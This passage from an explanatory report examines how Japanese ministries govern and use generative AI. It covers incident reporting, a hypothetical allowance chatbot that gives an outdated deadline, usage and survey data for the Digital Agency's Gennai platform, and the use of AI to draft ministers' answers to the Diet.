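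If the incident is also a cyberattack, the ministry's existing security procedure takes priority, and leaks of personal data follow a separate procedure. The guideline sets no deadline for reports to the secretariat. An officer has to judge whether an incident is serious, so few reports could mean either that systems are safe or that officers define "serious" narrowly.

### An illustration: a chatbot for citizens

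Suppose a ministry wants a chatbot on its website to answer parents' questions about a child allowance. The steps in this hypothetical example follow the current guideline.

The planner first defines the aim, perhaps to reduce telephone enquiries, and brings together someone who knows the allowance and someone who knows AI. They also consider whether a shared government system could do the job.

The next step is the risk test, and the project looks high-risk on all three factors: a wrong answer could cost a family money, the general public will use the chatbot, and no official will read each reply before the parent does. The chief AI officer agrees and reports the project, its purpose and the planned safeguards to the advisory board. The board might recommend that the chatbot explain the general rules and send questions about individual cases to staff.

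Because the public will use the chatbot, it must meet extra requirements. It must make clear that its answers come from AI, must not improperly steer people's decisions, and must limit unfair bias. Parents will probably type in details about their families, so the planner also includes the privacy requirement, asking for a system that uses those details only to answer the person who entered them. The contract forbids the supplier from using them for anything else and requires it to help investigate incidents.

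The team tests the chatbot with difficult questions, such as one from a parent who has moved between cities. It also writes terms of use and asks each user to accept them. Once the service opens, officials check a sample of conversations every week, on a schedule they set themselves.

Then the application deadline changes, but an old page stays in the document collection. The chatbot gives the old date with a link to that page. A parent who trusts the answer applies late and loses several months of payments. The usual checks could easily miss this mistake because the answer matches its source. The requirement to keep the system's data in good condition would have prevented it.

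When the parent complains, the officials running the chatbot inform the chief AI officer. They remove the page, suspend answers about deadlines and check the logs for others who received the wrong date. The officer reports to the board's secretariat at once, and again after the problem is fixed. Other ministries can then check their own chatbots for outdated pages. The guideline has no rule on compensation, so whether the parent gets the money back would depend on the law governing the allowance and the general law of state liability.

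## What the records of AI use by civil servants show

The fullest public record of how Japanese officials use generative AI covers Gennai, a platform the Digital Agency opened to all its staff in May 2025. The record shows in detail how often people used Gennai and what they thought of it, but contains much less on whether its answers were right.

### How Gennai works

Officials sign in through an internal portal and pick a tool. Some tools are for general work, such as chat, translation and transcription. Others are for government tasks, such as correcting official prose or answering questions about the travel-expenses system. By August 2026 there were more than 40 tools, according to the Digital Agency (デジタル庁).

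The tools send requests to language models from outside companies. In August 2025, staff could choose Amazon's Nova Lite or one of two Anthropic models, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A year later, the chat tool offered Nova Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8.

Gennai can handle information up to "confidentiality 2", which covers material that is not secret but could do harm if it leaked. Each ministry decides how much of this material its staff may enter. Under the design principles that the Digital Agency presented in September 2026, the models process requests on the Government Cloud inside Japan, and contracts bar suppliers from using officials' inputs or the answers to train models. These measures protect against leaks to suppliers but don't stop officials from pasting wrong answers into documents.

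The tool for researching Diet answers searches parliamentary minutes for what the government has already said on a topic, and shows dates and links. Officials need this because new answers have to be consistent with earlier ones. But some committee minutes reach the database more than a month late, so the newest statements can be missing. The legal research tool, Lawsy, writes detailed reports in answer to legal questions. One official used it while drafting a ministerial ordinance, to see possible wordings and the grounds for them. Others found it useful for starting research in unfamiliar areas of law, where readers are least likely to notice a mistake.

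The agency argues for building its own tools because officials who know the work can respond to users quickly and keep improving the tools. It also wants parts that it can replace separately, to avoid dependence on one product. The term "in-house" fits the specialised government tools better than the main web application, which the agency adapted from open-source software by Amazon's cloud business. In 2026 the agency also hired NTT Data to develop the platform further.

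The only documentation of Kusunoki's part in the design is a brief mention in his own slides. The minutes of the advisory board's January 2026 meeting, published by the Digital Agency (デジタル庁), record no remark by him in the discussion of Gennai.

### Three months of use inside the agency

Between May and July 2025, about 950 of the agency's roughly 1,200 staff (79 per cent) used Gennai at least once. They used it more than 65,000 times, generally counting each prompt as one use. That is almost 70 uses per user, or about five a week.

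Few people used it at anything like that average rate. デジタル庁 published this breakdown, to which the percentages are added here:

| Uses in three months | Users | Share of users |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | 178 | 19% |
| 5 to 9 | 126 | 13% |
| 10 to 29 | 232 | 25% |
| 30 to 99 | 224 | 24% |
| 100 or more | 184 | 19% |

The median user falls in the 10 to 29 band, or roughly one or two prompts a week. The 184 heaviest users would account for more than half of all prompts even if everyone else had reached the top of their band.

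Only about 350 people, or 29 per cent of staff, used Gennai in an average week. Prompts peaked at 6,907 in the week of 26 May and fell to 3,916 in the week of 21 July, although the number of users barely changed, from 350 to 351. The possible reasons the agency suggested for changes in use included staff transfers, busy periods, a redesigned screen and growing skill. A drop in prompts could mean that people had lost interest, or that they now got a usable answer at the first attempt.

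Junior officials and specialists from private companies used Gennai most, while half of the section chiefs did not use it. Section chiefs presumably approve much of what their juniors write, so some were probably reviewing AI-assisted drafts with no experience of how the tool fails.

At the January 2026 board meeting, the secretariat said that about half of the agency's staff had never entered a prompt as of August 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the figures above. The secretariat may have meant the section chiefs or counted differently, but the minutes do not explain the discrepancy. The 79 per cent figure is better supported because it comes with weekly counts and a full distribution.

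The secretariat also told the board that it did not know what people used the chat tool for, though chat was the most popular tool, with 717 users against 378 for the next. It could have found out by reading the prompts but had seen no need to. A board member suggested having a language model classify them instead. The secretariat promised to consider what was possible, noting that other ministries worried about leaks.

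### The staff survey

At the end of the three months, the agency asked staff eight questions: how often they used Gennai, how much it improved efficiency, how satisfied they were, how much they would need it in future, what was good, what needed fixing, how their work had improved and what features they wanted. The last two were optional. The agency received 110 replies, a response rate of about 9 per cent.

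Of these, 87 people, or 79 per cent, thought Gennai helped their efficiency, but only 24 of them thought it helped a great deal. Average scores for satisfaction and future need were between 3.7 and 4.2 out of 5.

The respondents used Gennai more often than staff in general. Eighty of the 110 used it daily or several times a week, whereas fewer than a third of all staff used it in a typical week. The 79 per cent of respondents who found it helpful therefore can't be taken to represent the whole agency. The share of staff who tried Gennai is also 79 per cent, but this is a coincidence.

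The written comments are more informative than the scores. Respondents said they saved time on meeting minutes, proofreading, English documents and spreadsheet macros. One estimated saving ten minutes per set of meeting minutes, and another estimated saving two hours a week from comparing a contractor's minutes with a transcript. These figures are recollections, and another respondent who expected large savings said nobody had measured them yet.

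Many of the complaints concerned quality. Users wrote that Gennai stated false things as fact, gave wrong answers even when they pointed it to a specific source, and suggested programming functions that did not exist. Several found the models older and weaker than those they used privately. Long PDFs came back only partly translated, web research lacked sources, and the number of tools made it hard to choose one. Newer models have since replaced those the users criticised, so some of these complaints are probably out of date. But the missing sources and the confusing choice of tools were design problems that a better model alone would not fix.

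### From one agency to 180,000 officials

In October 2025 the agency said it would cooperate with OpenAI. The Japan Times reported that agency staff would get access to OpenAI's models and that the two organizations might develop an application together. OpenAI planned to obtain ISMAP security certification. The agency's August 2026 list of models in the chat tool still included only those from Amazon and Anthropic.

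A few hundred officials in other ministries began using Gennai in January 2026. The large trial followed in May and runs until March 2027, according to the Digital Agency's *Launch of Large-Scale Pilot Project of Government AI "GENNAI" targeting 180,000 Employees*. The agency says that about 100,000 officials had access by 29 May and that the defence, health and trade ministries were among those still to join. The target of 180,000 covers all headquarters staff and some in regional offices. From fiscal 2027 ministries are supposed to pay for Gennai from their own budgets, which will test its value more than a free trial does.

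These figures count people who have access to Gennai. If other ministries follow the pattern of the agency's own trial, the number of regular users will be much smaller. The agency has a dashboard that tracks actual use, but outsiders cannot see it.

The agency also wants to test Japanese models, partly for their handling of Japanese and partly to reduce reliance on foreign suppliers. It signed contracts with five companies. Three of their models, NTT Data's tsuzumi 2, Fujitsu's Takane 32B and Preferred Networks' PLaMo 2.0 Prime, were to run on SAKURA Cloud, a Japanese service, according to the Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models*. In tests planned for September to November 2026, officials would compare answers without knowing which model wrote them and choose the one they preferred. Hiding the names removes bias for or against Japanese products.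 But officials may prefer a wrong answer because it is better written, so the agency will also need tests with known answers. It has said it will run its own evaluation before buying any Japanese model.

The Digital Agency introduced Agent Chat and GENAI Workbench on 20 October 2026, according to its *Government AI GENAI*. They let officials write down a work procedure as a "skill" for an AI agent to carry out, sometimes over hundreds of steps. The number of prompts will become even less useful as a measure of AI use, because a single prompt may now start an afternoon's work.

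### The survey of ministries and its zero incidents

Gennai is one of several hundred AI systems that ministries report to the advisory board. In one round of these reports, summarised in the Digital Agency's *2025年度第2回 各府省庁生成AIシステム定期報告概要* (2026), 275 of 306 systems, or about 90 per cent, were in use. Every ministry had at least one, and 17 of 25 had made generative AI available throughout the organisation. MLex's *Japan foresees widespread government GenAI use by 2027* (2026) mistakenly gives the 90 per cent as the share of government agencies using generative AI by September 2025. It also says that no risk incidents were reported.

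By the end of December the number of systems in use had risen to 282 of 319, and still no ministry had reported an incident, according to デジタル庁. About two-thirds of the systems for officials served a single section or less. The number of systems using sensitive or personal information rose from 58 to 81 in three months. Ministries also listed 42 systems that they had stopped using, mostly general-purpose ones.

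AI errors can occur even when no incidents are reported, because an error reaches the board only if somebody notices it, realises that AI caused it, considers it serious enough and reports it. The Digital Agency's own staff had complained of false answers that summer, during the period with no reported incidents. Presumably they caught those mistakes, or nobody thought them serious enough to report.

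The survey form also became less informative, because the agency dropped the details of risk cases and kept only their number to save ministries work. At the January meeting, board member Shibayama proposed collecting near misses as well as incidents and sharing warnings. This would help a great deal, because officials in one ministry may miss a false answer that an official in another has caught. The secretariat replied that it would share risk cases if they occurred, but did not agree to collect near misses.

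### Drafting answers to the Diet

Drafting ministers' answers in the Diet became the most public use of Gennai. Jiji Press reported in *Japan Govt to Use AI to Help Draft Parliamentary Responses* (2026) that Matsumoto, then digital minister, told an upper house committee on 3 April 2026 that AI would help draft the answers to reduce the burden on officials. He also said he wanted to be among the first to use it. Officials often write these answers in the short time between receiving a question and the debate.

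In May, Umemura Mizuho of the opposition party Sanseito asked in the full upper house how much AI had contributed to the answer she was about to hear, and warned against hackneyed, formulaic language. Matsumoto replied that Gennai had drafted the answer. He said that staff produce a draft with Gennai and check its facts, and that he reviews and approves the final text. Digital Today reported that he found it difficult to quantify AI's share of the work.

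Matsumoto also argued that faster drafting would leave staff more time to examine the content, making answers less formulaic. That is possible, but time spent on extra checking can't also go toward shortening working days, the aim he gave in April. His account makes clear who is responsible for an answer, and having a named minister approve the text is a real safeguard. How well it works depends on how many errors staff find and how many they miss, and he gave no figures for either.

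On 30 October 2026 the agency went beyond searching old answers and released a prototype that drafts new ones. The prototype, designed by NTT Docomo Business, analyses the question, finds supporting documents, writes a draft to fit the chosen position, predicts follow-up questions and looks for contradictions. The agency recruited 102 experienced officials from 16 ministries to evaluate it. Checking for contradictions should catch a draft that departs from earlier answers, but if an earlier answer was wrong, the new one may repeat the error.

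In the principles it drafted for Gennai in August 2026, the agency recognised the danger of weak human checking. It warned that heavy reliance on AI can erode critical thinking and skill, and said officials should remain able to do important work without it. This applies especially to junior staff, who learn much of their job by writing the drafts that AI now produces.

### Measuring accuracy and time saved

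Tests by specialists can show how accurate a tool's answers are, which usage counts don't measure. The internal affairs ministry described one such test of a tool for handling freedom-of-information requests. The Digital Agency had built the tool's prototype. In November 2025 a tester asked how to disclose a document larger than A3. The tool did not find a clear rule and gave a vague answer, which scored 3 for accuracy. The developers found that it gave simplified overview slides the same weight as detailed manuals. They changed the priorities, and by January 2026 the answer to the same question scored 5.

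The ministry's published example shows that the choice and order of documents can matter as much as the model, and that finding the fault took someone who knew the rules. Because it is only an example, it does not give an accuracy rate for the whole tool.

Evidence on time saved is weaker. The agency's most striking figure comes from a survey of rice farmers, where AI helped the agriculture ministry test more than 20 hypotheses against about 8,000 replies. The agency estimated that the analysis took three days, compared with two months for one official working without AI. Nobody did the analysis without AI to check the two-month figure, but the saving was probably large. Chat tools may save much less. The agency has found that limited use of chat tools brings little fundamental improvement, according to Apolitical, a learning platform for public servants.

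One project in the September 2025 survey had better measures. Its targets were 30 per cent cuts in drafting time, reviewers' time and the share of drafts that reviewers send back. Measuring all three would show whether AI saves work or only moves it from drafters to reviewers. The survey did not give results for the project.

The agency built the police a filter that finds social media posts recruiting people for crimes. It cut the posts officers had to read by about two thirds. That is useful if the discarded posts were harmless, which the police could check by reading a random sample.
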